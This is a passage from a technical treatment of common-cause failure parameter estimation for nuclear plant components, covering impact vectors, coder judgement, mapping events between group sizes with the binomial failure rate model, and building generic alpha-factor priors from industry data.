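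The database's totals count both events as common-cause failures, but together they add only 0.125 joint failures and 3.25 single failures to the calculation. The second event can lower an alpha factor because its ratio of joint failures to all failures is only 0.025 / 1.475, or 0.017. For example, adding it to a record in which α_2 is 0.0205, the industry mean used for the emergency pumps, would lower the estimate slightly.

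The other ten vectors contain only whole numbers. One represents the failure of all four components in a group. The remaining nine are events such as (0, 1, 0, 0), in which two components out of four failed outright and nobody doubted the timing or the cause. INL classes these nine as partial because some of the components kept working. The label "partial" therefore covers both events with limited damage and events the coder was unsure about, and only the uncertain events need fractions. The twelve examples come from three reactors, so they are a poor guide to how common fractions are overall.

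Partial events of both kinds affect the final estimates considerably. Ma and colleagues used 212 partial events and 56 complete ones from 1997–2015 to obtain the industry mean α_2 of 0.0205. After conversion to groups of two, the partial events contribute 31.2 joint failures and the complete events 31.1, against about 2,980 single failures. Without the joint failures from partial events, α_2 would have been about 0.010, half as large. This difference overstates the influence of judgement, since many of the 212 events were presumably as clear-cut as the nine in the examples.

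### How much one weight can change

For a single type of component, the result can depend on one coder's choice. For example, the industry data for diesel generators that failed to start contain only one joint failure. Suppose that both generators had certainly failed, but the coder had been less sure that they counted as a joint failure. The estimates would have changed as follows.

| Timing and cause weight x | Joint count | Single count | α_2 from these data alone | α_2 after updating the industry prior |
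|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 145.4 | 0.0068 | 0.0087 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 146.4 | 0.0034 | 0.0057 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 147.2 | 0.0007 | 0.0033 |

Lowering one of the two factors by a single level, from 1 to 0.5, halves the estimate from the data alone. Lowering it to 0.1 cuts that estimate to a tenth. The final estimate, which includes the prior, then falls by a factor of 2.6 rather than 10, but only because the prior adds half a joint failure of its own.

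It is hard to check whether the levels are right. A degradation value of 0.5 implies that pumps in that condition would fail in half of real emergencies, but crews repair degraded pumps when they find them, so nobody observes whether those pumps would have failed. The shared cause factor is also hard to check when an investigation ends without finding the root cause. The levels are a convention for turning "probably" and "possibly" into numbers, and values twice or half as large would be difficult to refute.

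The formula for F_k also assumes that degraded components would fail or survive independently, because it multiplies their degradation values. For example, if one of three pumps has failed and two are degraded, with degradation values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and no doubt about timing or cause, multiplication gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). But if the two degraded pumps have the same wear in the same bearing, so that a load heavy enough to stop one would stop the other, the vector should be (0.5, 0, 0.5). The expected number of failed pumps is two in both cases, but the count of triple failures doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

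The gap is wider for larger groups and milder faults. If four components each have an incipient fault rated 0.1, multiplying the ratings gives a one in ten thousand chance that all four would fail, whereas the chance is one in ten if they would fail or survive together. The truth for most events probably lies in between, but assuming independence is odd when the coder has already concluded that the components share a cause.

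### What averaging loses

An impact vector replaces several possible histories with their average. The average is the correct expected count, but it hides how much the possibilities differed. An analyst who updates a prior with 0.1 of a joint failure therefore gets a posterior as narrow as if 0.1 had been observed.

Alternatively, the analyst can carry every hypothesis through the whole calculation, updating the prior separately for each version of the record and then combining the posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses. For the diesel generators with x = 0.1, the posterior that counts the pair's failure as joint gets weight 0.1, and the posterior that counts it as two single failures gets weight 0.9. The combined distribution has a mean of 0.0033, the same as with the averaged vector, and a standard deviation of 0.0048 instead of 0.0044, so using the averaged vector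 makes little difference when only one event is doubtful.

Averaging impact vectors causes much larger errors when many events depend on the same unanswered question. For example, a record might contain 140 single failures and ten pairs in which both components failed. All ten pairs used one supplier's lubricant, and the analyst thinks it equally likely that the lubricant caused the failures or had nothing to do with them. The averaged vectors for the pairs add up to 5 joint failures and 10 single ones. Updating the industry prior with these counts and the 140 single failures gives a mean α_2 of 0.031 and a 90% range of about 0.013 to 0.055.

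The averaged calculation counts five joint failures, but the analyst believes there were either ten, if the lubricant was to blame, or none. The mean is 0.061 in the first case and 0.003 in the second, and both values lie outside the averaged calculation's 90% range. Carrying the two hypotheses separately gives almost the same overall mean, 0.032, but a standard deviation two and a half times as large and a 90% range from nearly zero to about 0.085. The dispute over setpoint failures is similar, because one answer about what counts as a failure applies to 53 events.

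An event's relevance to a particular plant can also be uncertain. Siu and Mosleh (1989), in *Treating Data Uncertainties in Common-Cause Failure Analysis*, account for this by treating the database itself as uncertain in a Bayesian calculation. At a plant whose pumps stand in separate rooms, an analyst might think it only 20% likely that the failure of two pumps in one humid room could have happened there. INL's software lets analysts change an event's weights for their own plant, so they could count this one as 0.2 of a joint failure. But if the record contained several such events, their relevance would all depend on the same separation between the pumps, and the averaged counts would again look more certain than they are.

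Listing every case soon becomes impractical for the full treatment. Just two hypotheses for each of the 212 partial events of 1997–2015 would give more than 10^63 possible records. Analysts can instead draw one version of the record at random, update the prior with it, and repeat this a few thousand times. Events whose interpretation depends on the same unresolved question need to share a single draw, or the simulation will miss the correlation between them, which is the reason to run it.

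Vaurio (2002) uses a more compact method, with weights that distinguish one event of a given size from two within the same observation. A plain impact vector records 1.25 single failures for the greased pumps. Weights like Vaurio's would give a 0.5 probability of one single failure and a 0.375 probability of two, which is enough to calculate the spread as well as the average. Vaurio uses the weights to derive the distribution of a system's common-cause failure rates, combining the uncertainty about what happened with the statistical uncertainty from having few events. The results are inputs to a method that pools data from many plants.

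*Methods for Estimating Parameters of the Common Cause Failure Model* (2024) goes further and proposes doing without the analyst's probabilities. It objects that the numbers in an impact vector are subjective, and offers a new way to describe events in which the exact number of failed components is unknown. In the usual statistical treatment of such events, an analyst who knows only that two or three pumps failed can take α_2 + α_3 as the probability of the observation. The estimate then divides the event between two and three failures in proportion to the alpha factors that the rest of the data support.

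For groups of three, Ma and colleagues' means are 0.0144 for α_2 and 0.0047 for α_3, a ratio of about three to one. Replacing the analyst's judgement with this ratio would change INL's example from (0, 0.9, 0.1) to roughly (0, 0.75, 0.25), making its count of triple failures two and a half times as large. That might be an improvement if the 0.1 was a guess, but it would discard the best evidence available if an engineer had taken the third pump apart and found it nearly sound.

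### How far analysts differ

INL uses review to try to reduce the effect of individual judgement. Two data analysts check that each event is a common-cause failure and that it is coded correctly. A risk analyst then reviews the events and results for consistency, and outside experts, usually from an industry owners' group, make a final check. Ma and colleagues say that the coding still depends on engineering judgement, since analysts can read the same report differently and make different assumptions about what the plant needed the equipment to do. Review produces one agreed vector for each event, which helps consistency but gives little information about how much separate teams would have differed.

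Measuring how much impact vectors differ between analysts requires a benchmark exercise in which several analysts work on the same material. The European and Scandinavian exercises of 1987 provide only indirect evidence. The choice of model mattered so little in them that the interpretation of the data is a likely source of disagreement, but this does not show how large the differences between impact vectors would be.

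*Study of common cause failures. Phase I* aimed to demonstrate that analysts could extract common-cause data from event reports consistently and reproducibly. It included a benchmark test of a six-class classification system, whose classes included independent failures, cascade failures and several kinds of multiple failure. However, choosing a class is easier to reproduce than choosing a weight. Two analysts could agree on the class of the greased-pump event but choose shared cause factors of 0.5 and 0.1, so their joint counts would differ by a factor of five.

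A Nordic and German working group tried to reduce this variation by replacing part of the judgement with rules. *C-Book* (Håkansson and Johanson, 2016) describes the procedure. Analysts rate each component in the group as completely failed, degraded, showing an incipient fault, or working. A formula then converts the ratings into an impact vector, so analysts who agree on the ratings get the same vector.

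The working group decided that the formula should use the high bound, the most conservative interpretation the data allow, if two or more components have failed completely. It also uses the high bound if there is no clear pattern, as with the greased pumps, where one had failed and one was degraded. If at most one component has failed completely and at least two others have lesser faults, the formula uses a less conservative approach based on the kind of scenarios an expert would consider. This applies, for example, to a group of four pumps with one failed, two degraded and one working.

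The exception exists because experts had been less conservative in such cases. The group developed its formula with the help of existing assessments of diesel generators and pumps, and found that its results were still more conservative, on average, than the experts' own, though this does not show by how much. The group therefore calibrated the formula against experts' conclusions, not against how often degraded components fail when a plant needs them.

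Analysts still have to rate the components, and a formula will turn a careless rating into a precise-looking vector. Håkansson and Johanson stress that input quality is critical for any automatic treatment. The Nordic group therefore has a team review each event with a standard form.

Even with fixed rules, the estimates change considerably as events accumulate. *Update of the Common Cause Failure Reliability Data Book* (Håkansson and Johanson, 2022) describes a second edition based on about twice as much data as the first. The estimated rate at which both diesel generators in a pair fail to start roughly doubled. Most of the estimated rates for motor-operated valves halved, and those for check valves fell by 50–70%.

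For one component type, a disagreement of one level in a coder's weight has about the same effect as doubling the data. Both effects are small compared with the remaining statistical uncertainty. In the second edition, the 95th percentile of the rate for the pair of generators is about 34 times the median, so a dispute over a factor of two or three would hardly alter the overall range. Coders' judgements matter more in estimates that pool hundreds of events. Statistical uncertainty shrinks as events accumulate, but if coders tend to be too ready or too reluctant to see a shared cause, a larger database will contain the same bias.

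## Mapping events to plants with different equipment

Suppose a plant has four pumps in one building, and two of them failed because steam got into badly sealed control cabinets. An analyst wants to use this event for a target plant that has two pumps in separate rooms. The separating walls might have kept the steam from one of them, and the target plant has fewer pairs of pumps that could fail together.

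Analysts adjust for differences in design and group size separately. They first judge whether the event could have happened at the target plant, given its design and defences, and express that judgement as a weight between 0 and 1. They then convert the event counts to the target plant's group size, for example from a group of four components to a group of two. Converting to a smaller group, called mapping down, requires little more than counting. Converting to a larger group, called mapping up, requires an estimate of how components that did not exist at the original plant would have behaved.

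### Whether the event could have happened at the target plant

The weight depends on the two conditions that every common-cause event requires, a cause and a coupling factor. If the target plant's cabinets have permanent seals that a mechanic cannot leave open, the cause is missing, and the event should count for little or nothing. If the cabinets are of the same kind but stand in separate rooms, the cause remains, so steam could still disable one pump, but the coupling is weaker.

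The distinction affects the impact vector. Suppose both pumps of a pair failed, giving the vector (0, 1), and the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the same thing could have happened at the target plant. If the doubt is about the cause, the adjusted vector is (0, 0.2), because nothing fails in the other 80% of cases. If the doubt is about the coupling, the vector is (0.8, 0.2), because only one pump fails in the other 80% of cases. Multiplying the whole vector by 0.2 is therefore correct only when the doubt is about the cause.

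The target plant may also require different performance from its equipment. Mosleh and colleagues point out that whether a component has failed depends on what it has to do, so analysts may classify the same event differently for two plants. A pump that delivers 70% of its rated flow has failed if the plant needs 90%, but not if the plant needs 50%.

Weighting of this kind can bias the estimate because analysts often have detailed descriptions of joint failures but only a total for single failures. An analyst who discards half of the joint failures as irrelevant and keeps all the single failures will cut α_2 by about half. If half of the single failures were also irrelevant, α_2 should not have changed.

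The other bias arises because the weight cannot exceed one. By rereading other plants' events, the analyst can identify those that the target plant's defences would have stopped, but not the events that those plants avoided through defences the target plant lacks. Where the target plant is more vulnerable, the analyst can raise a component's degradation value, but only for a recorded event.

### Mapping down by counting subsets

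An event disables only pumps A and B in a group of four pumps, A, B, C and D. To map this event to a plant with two pumps, the analyst treats that plant's pumps as one of the six pairs that can be drawn from the four: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD or CD. One pair contains both failed pumps, four contain one, and one contains neither. The event therefore counts as 1/6 of a double failure and 4/6, or 2/3, of a single failure at the two-pump plant.

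These counts add up to 5/6, and the missing sixth is the chance that the smaller plant would have had nothing to report. For an event in which K components fail out of M, the expected count of k failures in a group of m is

C(K, k) C(M−K, m−k) / C(M, m).

The numerator is the number of smaller groups that contain exactly k of the failed components, and the denominator is the total number of smaller groups. The results for smaller groups drawn from a group of four are as follows.

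| Failed in the group of four | Counts in a group of three (single, double, triple) | Counts in a pair (single, double) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3/4, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Two | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2/3, 1/6 |
| Three | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Four | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The calculation assumes that the components are interchangeable, so any two of the four are as likely to fail together as any other two. It also assumes that a shared cause arises as often at a plant with two pumps as at a plant with four. That may be true of design errors, but a maintenance crew with only two pumps to service has fewer opportunities to make a mistake.

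The pumps are not interchangeable if A and B are in one room and C and D are in another. Steam will then disable AB or CD, but not AC. For a target plant with both pumps in one room, the event should count as half of a double failure, because the steam entered one of two rooms and the target plant has only one such room. For a target plant with its pumps in separate rooms, the event should count as one single failure and no double failure. The figure of 1/6 averages over these cases, since only two of the six possible pairs share a room.

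If an analyst maps the event down to 1/6 and then multiplies by 0.2 because a wall separates the target plant's pumps, the analyst counts the wall's benefit twice. When the source report shows where each pump stood, it is safer to work out the counts directly from the layout.

Counts of independent failures also need converting. If four pumps produce 40 independent failures in a given time, two pumps should produce 20. But as Ma and colleagues explain, the NRC's reliability data do not include the size of the group in which each independent failure occurred. INL's software therefore uses the average size of the groups that had relevant common-cause events, which usually differs from the average for all groups.

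The substitute average is likely to be too large, because larger groups have more ways to suffer a joint failure. Suppose 300 independent failures occurred in groups with an average size of three, but the groups with common-cause events had an average size of four. For a two-component group, the software would convert the 300 failures to 150 instead of 200, which would raise α_2 by about a third.

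### Mapping up with the binomial failure rate model

When two pumps fail at a plant that has only two, nothing in the record shows what would have happened to a third and a fourth. INL fills the gap with the binomial failure rate model. In this model, shocks strike the whole group from outside, and each component then fails with probability ρ, independently of the others. A shock that fails k components out of m has the probability

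C(m, k) ρ^k (1−ρ)^(m−k).

The smaller group is treated as if it were part of the larger one. Pumps A and B are the pair in the record, and C and D are the imaginary additions. If A and B both failed, the model leaves three possibilities for the other two:

- Neither fails, with probability (1−ρ)², so the event is a double failure.
- One fails, with probability 2ρ(1−ρ), so it is a triple failure.
- Both fail, with probability ρ², so it is a quadruple failure.

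With ρ = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The published method then corrects for double failures in a group of four that a plant with only A and B could never record. Four pumps can form six failed pairs, and one of those pairs is C and D. A plant with only A and B could record a failure from the other five, so the method multiplies the double count by 6/5. The final counts are 0.3 double, 0.5 triple and 0.25 quadruple failures.

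Their sum is 1.05. The extra 0.05 is an allowance for other events, in which A and B kept running. Ma and colleagues defend the allowance by comparing it with the treatment of independent failures, where converting 20 single failures in a pair to 40 in a group of four also adds failures in components the pair did not have.

For any two group sizes, the formula in Ma and colleagues' report is

n_K(M) = C(M, K) / [C(M, K) − C(M−m, K)] × Σ C(M−m, K−k) ρ^(K−k) (1−ρ)^((M−m)−(K−k)) n_k(m).

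Here n_k(m) is the number of events with k failures in the smaller group, and n_K(M) is the expected number with K failures in the larger group. The sum runs over the values of k, starting at one, that could become K failures in the larger group. The fraction in front corrects for events that the smaller group could not reveal because every failure was in the added components. It equals one when K is larger than M−m, since there are then too few added components to contain all K failures.

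The result depends heavily on ρ. For one double failure in a pair, mapped up to a group of four, the formula gives these counts:

| ρ | Double | Triple | Quadruple | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.768 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1.128 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.027 | 0.255 | 0.7225 | 1.0045 |

### What the pair's record leaves out

Sixteen shocks to a group of four pumps, with ρ = 0.5, provide a check on the method. On average, one shock causes no failures, four cause one failure, six cause two, four cause three, and one causes four. If we look only at pumps A and B, on average both fail in four shocks, only one fails in eight shocks, and neither fails in four shocks.

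Mapping up the four double failures gives 1.2 double, 2 triple and 1 quadruple failures. Mapping up the eight single failures gives 4 single, 4.8 double and 2 triple failures. The two sets add up to the correct totals of 4 single, 6 double, 4 triple and 1 quadruple failures.

In practice, the eight single failures are usually missing from the calculation, because when one pump of a pair fails and the other works, the coder has little reason to suspect a shock and normally records an independent failure. Calculating from the double failures alone gives the right number of quadruple failures, but only half of the triple failures and a fifth of the double ones, whatever the value of ρ. An analyst who relies on data from pairs will therefore tend to underestimate partial failures of a larger group, even if ρ is correct.

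The formula also corrects some entries in a table of mapping rules from the NRC's earlier guidance. For the double count in a group of four, the old table multiplies a pair's double failures by (1−ρ)² and its single failures by 5ρ(1−ρ)/2. The general formula multiplies them by 6(1−ρ)²/5 and 12ρ(1−ρ)/5. Both versions give exactly six double failures for the sixteen shocks, although Ma and colleagues treat the older entry as an error. The old rule assigns the whole allowance for unseen events to the single failures, while the new one divides it between single and double failures. If the single failures are missing, the four double failures map to 1 double failure under the old rule and 1.2 under the new one.

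Ma and colleagues' appendix contains two slips. Some worked lines print (1−ρ)² where the general formula has (1−ρ), which would reduce the triple count in the example from 0.5 to 0.25. The closing remark also identifies the triple count as the wrong entry in the 1998 table, but the derivation and the general formula show that the error is in the double count.

### Estimating ρ

The NRC's coding manual estimates ρ from an impact vector. If f_i is the count for i failures in a group of m, then

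ρ = Σ i(i−1) f_i / [(m−1) Σ i f_i].

For a pair, the formula for ρ gives the share of component failures that belong to a joint failure. If both pumps certainly failed from one cause, the vector is (0, 1) and the formula gives ρ = 1, which would mean that every further pump was sure to fail as well. The manual limits ρ to a maximum of 0.85, based on observed trends and empirical studies, so this maximum alone determines ρ for a clear double failure in a pair.

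INL's 2003 update of its parameter estimates found 0.85 very conservative and recommended 0.50, which INL has used since. For a double failure in a pair, the change reduced the quadruple count in a group of four by almost two-thirds, from 0.7225 to 0.25, without any new information about the event.

The formula can also give a low ρ when it is doubtful that a shock occurred, although that doubt is no reason to think a real shock would have been mild. For event 219-1998-0207, the doubtful pair with the vector (1.8, 0.1), it gives ρ = 0.1, so the quadruple count after mapping up to a group of four is 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001. If the analyst instead gave a 10% weight to a joint failure with ρ = 0.5, the quadruple count would be 0.025, or 25 times as large.

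Kvam published the same estimator in 1996. Ma and colleagues note that Kvam's method requires analysts to accurately separate single failures caused by a shock from other single failures, which INL generally cannot do. They therefore propose estimating ρ from pooled data instead of event by event, using only events with at least two failed components.

Pairs then provide no information about ρ, because every qualifying event in a pair has exactly two failures, whatever the value of ρ. The analyst needs groups of three or more components, where some shocks cause only two failures and others cause more.

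In a group of three, the chance that a shock fails all three, given that it fails at least two, is ρ / (3−2ρ). If t is the fraction of these events that are triple failures, solving for ρ gives

ρ = 3t / (1+2t).

A record of eight double failures and two triple failures has t = 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.43 for ρ. With nine doubles and one triple, the estimate is 0.25. With ten doubles and no triples, it is zero, because any ρ above zero gives some chance of a triple failure, and the data fit best when that chance is smallest. The estimate is also zero for larger groups if no event has more than two failures.

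An estimate of ρ = 0 cannot be true, because such shocks would not fail any components. Using it for mapping up would turn each double failure in a pair into 1.2 double failures in a group of four, with no chance of losing three or four components. A record without joint failures causes the same problem for α_2, and a prior for ρ would be a natural remedy.

Ma and colleagues describe two ways to estimate ρ. Maximum likelihood finds the single value that best fits the data from all group sizes together. The method of moments matches averages from the data to those the model predicts, and gives a separate ρ for each group size. They see no best way to combine these separate values, and have not settled which method is preferable. They ran preliminary tests with pump data but left open whether INL should adopt the procedure. Both methods work with fractional counts, though the fractions make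 the uncertainty in ρ much harder to calculate.

The choice of ρ may have influenced published alpha factors. The NRC's 1998 guideline gives average values of 0.0242 for α_2 and 0.0258 for α_3 in groups of three. Just over half of the events with multiple failures are therefore triple failures, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.76. The averages from the 1997–2015 data, 0.0144 and 0.0047, correspond to a ρ of 0.49. Both values of ρ are close to the maximum that INL recommended around the time. Because the estimates include events that analysts had mapped up from pairs, the agreement between 0.49 and the later recommended maximum of 0.50 is only weak evidence that 0.50 is right. Real changes in the mix of failures may also account for part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.49.

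### Lethal shocks

A lethal shock is a cause that is certain to fail every component in the group. For example, if a flood fills the room that contains every pump, a third and a fourth pump would have failed with the first two. Analysts therefore map a lethal shock directly to a larger or smaller group. A lethal shock to a pair counts as one quadruple failure in a group of four, whereas an ordinary shock with ρ = 0.5 counts as 0.25 of a quadruple failure.

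It is hard to tell from the number of failures whether a shock was lethal. In a pair of pumps, an ordinary shock with ρ = 0.5 fails both a quarter of the time, which looks the same as a lethal shock, so the coder has to decide from the description of the cause. Even a small chance that the shock was lethal noticeably raises the expected quadruple count. If the coder puts that chance at 10% for a double failure, the expected count is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.325, compared with 0.25 if the shock was certainly not lethal.

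Analysts also have to exclude lethal shocks from the data for estimating ρ, because these shocks always fail every component and would raise the estimate for ordinary shocks. Ma and colleagues found only three events from 1997–2015 that coders had marked as lethal. INL's procedure for building priors handles all complete failures, lethal or not, by fitting a curve across group sizes. Ma and colleagues would prefer to map the lethal ones directly, but expect little effect on the results because there are so few.

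### Doubts about mapping up

The binomial model assumes that, once a shock occurs, each component fails independently with the same probability. Under this assumption, we can't use the failures of A and B to infer how severe the shock was when we estimate whether the imaginary pumps C and D would fail. Real shocks surely vary in severity. Slightly humid air might disable one cabinet in ten, and a jet of steam nine in ten, so a shock that has already disabled two pumps is more likely to have been severe.

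Suppose half of all shocks have ρ = 0.1 and half have ρ = 0.9, for an average of 0.5. A mild shock fails both pumps of a pair with probability 0.01 and a severe one with probability 0.81, so nearly 99% of double failures come from severe shocks. Given a double failure, the chance that two more pumps would also have failed is 0.80, whereas the average ρ implies 0.25. The old maximum of 0.85 gives 0.72, which is closer in this case. An analyst who estimates one ρ for all shocks will underestimate complete failures of large groups whenever severity varies.

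Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method, especially mapping up, has been questioned, and cite a 1999 article by Vaurio. Even mapping down, which needs no ρ, has competing versions. In *Consistent mapping of common cause failure rates and alpha factors*, Vaurio (2007) compares two sets of rules for converting failure rates and their uncertainties from larger to smaller systems. In *Is mapping a part of common cause failure quantification?*, Vaurio treats the conversion as one of several linked choices, along with which plants to take data from and how to combine the data.

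*Further Development of the GRS Common Cause Failure Quantification Method* (Stiller, Kreuser and Verstegen) describes a German alternative that needs no separate mapping step, the coupling model of the reactor safety organisation GRS. German plants have groups of several sizes for most types of component, so the model extrapolates from one size to another automatically. It also carries forward the uncertainty from sparse data, expert judgement and differences between the plants in the pool. The extrapolation still depends on assumptions about how components would fail in groups that nobody observed.

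Ma and colleagues respond to these doubts by saying that mapping adds uncertainty but seems reasonable when data are scarce. Without it, analysts would have to estimate the parameters for groups of four using only events from groups of four, and most component types have too few of those. Although mapping has been used for nearly thirty years, Ma and colleagues recommend a survey of other methods. They also want sensitivity studies that compare mapping with the alternatives and examine how the differences affect decisions, such as how serious the NRC judges an inspection finding to be.

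A simple test is to vary ρ and compare the resulting counts of system failures. Suppose the only relevant events for a plant with four pumps are ten in which both pumps of a two-pump system failed. If one working pump is enough, the four-pump system fails only when all four pumps do. The ten events then count as 0.4 system failures with ρ = 0.2, 2.5 with ρ = 0.5 and 7.2 with ρ = 0.85, an 18-fold range. If the plant needs two working pumps, the system fails when three or four are lost, and the counts are 3.6, 7.5 and 9.8, less than a threefold range. Collecting more events from two-pump systems would not narrow either range, because the same unknown ρ applies to all of them.

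## Building a generic prior from industry-wide events

Even with mapping, any one type of equipment usually has very few joint failures, and often none. A generic prior, built from events for all component types across the industry, gives the analyst a starting estimate of each alpha factor to update with the events for that type of equipment.

The mean α_2 of 0.0205 used in earlier examples comes from such a prior. It is based on about 3,000 failure events and on several choices that affect the result as much as the events do.

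### What the prior has to represent

The 1997–2015 record gives a fairly precise estimate of the industry average. With about 62 joint failures among 3,042 failure events, the 90% range for the average α_2 is roughly 0.016 to 0.025, ignoring errors in coding and mapping. But an analyst studying battery chargers needs a much wider range, because it has to cover how far battery chargers might differ from the average.

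A generic prior should carry much less weight than the full set of industry events used to build it. Suppose battery chargers have 100 failure events, of which 10 are joint. If the prior counted all 3,042 industry events at full weight, the updated estimate would be 0.023, and the battery charger data would hardly matter. If the prior had the same mean but the weight of only 23 events, the estimate would be 0.085.

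The NRC's 1998 guideline describes several ways to set the spread, including hierarchical Bayes. The analyst assumes that each plant has its own α_2, drawn from a population-wide distribution, and estimates that distribution from all the plants' records together. The distribution is narrow if the records differ no more than chance would produce, and wide if some plants clearly have more joint failures than others. In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) find that when no failures have occurred, borrowing data from similar equipment in this way often gives more accurate risk estimates than a noninformative prior. But the analyst needs enough events to see how much plants differ, and 268 common-cause events in 19 years across about 100 American reactors average fewer than three per reactor.

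The other main option is the constrained noninformative prior, which fixes the mean and otherwise assumes as little as possible. It starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for an unknown fraction, which has half a pseudo-count in each category. On its own, the Jeffreys prior for a pair of pumps would count half a joint failure and half a single one, giving an average α_2 of 0.5. This is far too high, and a short record would not correct it. After three single failures and no joint ones, the estimate would still be 0.125.

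Atwood's *Constrained Noninformative Priors in Risk Assessment* (1996) generalises the Jeffreys prior by adding a constraint, such as a known mean. The method transforms the parameter to a scale on which the data are about equally informative whatever its true value, then chooses the maximum-entropy distribution on that scale, which adds the least information beyond the constraint. Ma and colleagues note that this prior is usually broader than the hierarchical Bayes distribution.

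The 1998 guideline also describes how to combine these distributions into a Dirichlet distribution for larger groups, and how to first map all events to each group size so that every event contributes. The NRC used the mapping approach for its own priors, but the guideline does not give the details.

### The seven steps

Ma and colleagues followed the seven steps in an NRC white paper from January 2010, the best description of the procedure they could find. They used data for 1997–2015 and covered groups of 2 to 16 components and every failure mode except the disputed setpoint failures.

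1. Count the common-cause events by group size, with complete failures separate from partial ones. There are 268 events, 212 partial and 56 complete. Pairs account for 27 of the partial events and 34 of the complete ones.
2. Map all 212 partial events to pairs, which gives 31.164 double failures and 115.61 single ones. Rescale the independent failures too. The database contains 7,492.8 "effective" independent failures and the average group size is 5.23, so pairs get about 2/5.23 of the total, or 2,864.58.
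3. Fit a curve to the fraction of common-cause events that are complete, as a function of group size. For pairs, the fitted value is 0.5105.
4. Multiply this by the 61 events that occurred in pairs, which gives 31.140 complete failures, and add them to the mapped double failures. The total is 62.304.
5. Divide by the total number of failure events, 3,042.49. The result is α_2 = 0.0205.
6. Convert this mean into a beta distribution, here with a = 0.469 and b = 22.4.
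7. Check that a / (a + b) gives the mean from step 5.

The average group size in step 2 is probably too large. If the true average were 4 instead of 5.23, pairs would have about 3,746 independent failures and α_2 would fall 22% to 0.0159.

### Complete failures

Steps 3 and 4 treat complete failures differently from partial ones. Ma and colleagues think this was probably meant to keep mapping from creating too many complete failures. Mapping would add 22 complete failures to the 34 that occurred in pairs, and 27 to the 12 that occurred in groups of three.

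This concern is more convincing for mapping up than for mapping down. Of the 27 extra failures in groups of three, 17 come from multiplying complete failures of pairs by an assumed ρ of 0.5. But the 22 extra failures in pairs all come from larger groups in which every component failed, so any two of those components had certainly failed together.

The curve also makes joint failures look too rare relative to single ones. The calculation for pairs uses partial events and independent failures from groups of every size, but its number of complete failures depends on the 61 events that occurred in actual pairs. The table compares the published estimates with two alternatives calculated from the same counts.

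| Source of complete failures | Complete failures, pairs | α_2, pairs | Complete failures, groups of four | α_4, groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in groups of that size only | 34 | 0.0214 | 2 | 0.0010 |
| INL's fitted curve | 31.1 | 0.0205 | 10.8 | 0.0025 |
| Mapped from all sizes, ρ = 0.5 | 56 | 0.0284 | 24.5 | 0.0048 |

For pairs, the highest estimate is 39% above the published one. For groups of four, the estimates differ almost fivefold, and the published value depends heavily on the curve. The curve predicts 10.8 complete failures among the 63 common-cause events in groups of four, but only 2 occurred. If the curve were right, the probability of seeing two or fewer would be about 1 in 1,500.

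The method also causes sudden jumps between group sizes. Step 4 adds 2.4 complete failures for groups of eight because they had 32 common-cause events, but adds nothing for groups of nine, which had none. As a result, the estimated chance that a failure event disables the whole group is ten times as high for eight components as for nine. Ma and colleagues noticed similar spikes at sizes 12 and 16, and list the regression among the steps that need review.

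### Turning the mean into a distribution

In step 6, an INL program called CalcPrior finds a beta distribution that approximates the constrained noninformative prior. For a small mean μ, matching the mean and variance gives approximately

a = 0.5 − 1.5μ

b = a(1 − μ) / μ.

With μ = 0.0205, these formulas give the values in step 6. The first also matches the values of a in INL's earlier priors for pairs, from 2003 onwards, to within about 1%.

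The record therefore affects the prior for pairs only through its average, μ. The prior would be the same if INL had ten times as many events with the same average, because a stays close to half a joint failure. The total weight, a + b, is about a / μ, so halving the average roughly doubles both the weight and the number of real failures needed to move the estimate by a given proportion.

A Dirichlet distribution has one total weight for all its alpha factors, so the weight for larger groups must be a compromise. In groups of three, the constrained noninformative prior has a weight of about 33 events for α_2 and about 105 for α_3. The published prior has a weight of 59, their geometric mean. Ma and colleagues do not state this rule, but the geometric mean of the weights for α_2 and all higher alpha factors also matches the totals they published for groups of four and five.

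The prior's weight grows quickly with group size, from 23 events for pairs to 93 for groups of four and about 1,650 for groups of sixteen. The high-order alpha factors in a large group have tiny means, so each requires a prior with a very large weight. The same method and underlying events can therefore produce a prior that carries little information for pairs but outweighs a fairly long record for a large group.

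### How the generic value has changed

Ma and colleagues collected the earlier priors, which show how much the generic values have changed since 1998.

| Period of the data | Where the prior appeared | Mean α_2, pairs | Weight in events, pairs | Mean α_4, groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1995 | 1998 guideline | 0.0470 | 10.0 | 0.0186 |
| 1985–2003 | 2003 update | 0.0309 | 14.6 | 0.0037 |
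| 1991–2005 | 2005 update | 0.0406 | 10.7 | 0.0046 |
| 1991–2007 | 2007 update | 0.0257 | 17.9 | 0.0030 |
| 1995–2005 | 2010 white paper | 0.0175 | 27.1 | 0.0038 |
| 1997–2015 | INL's later revision | 0.0205 | 22.9 | 0.0025 |

The fall from 0.047 to 0.0205 is too large to be chance. Plants may have become better at preventing shared failures, and the steep decline in recorded common-cause events supports this explanation. But the values in between don't follow a steady trend, and some of the changes must come from the method.

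The drop in the average from 0.0406 in the 2005 prior to 0.0257 in the 2007 prior is much more likely to come from a change in the coding, the count of single failures or the calculation than from new data. Both priors use data from 1991 onwards, and the 2007 prior covers only two more years. New data alone could explain the drop only if those two years had more than half as many failure events as the previous fifteen, none of them joint failures.

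The 2010 white paper raises a similar problem, because its average for 1995–2005 is less than half the 2005 update's average for 1991–2005. For both averages to be right, α_2 for 1991–1994 would have to be about 0.10 if failures occurred at a steady rate, which is more than twice the average for 1980–1995. Even if failures were three times as frequent in those four years, it would have to be about 0.06. The white paper's curve explains some of the gap, since mapping the complete failures instead would have raised its value from 0.0175 to about 0.024.

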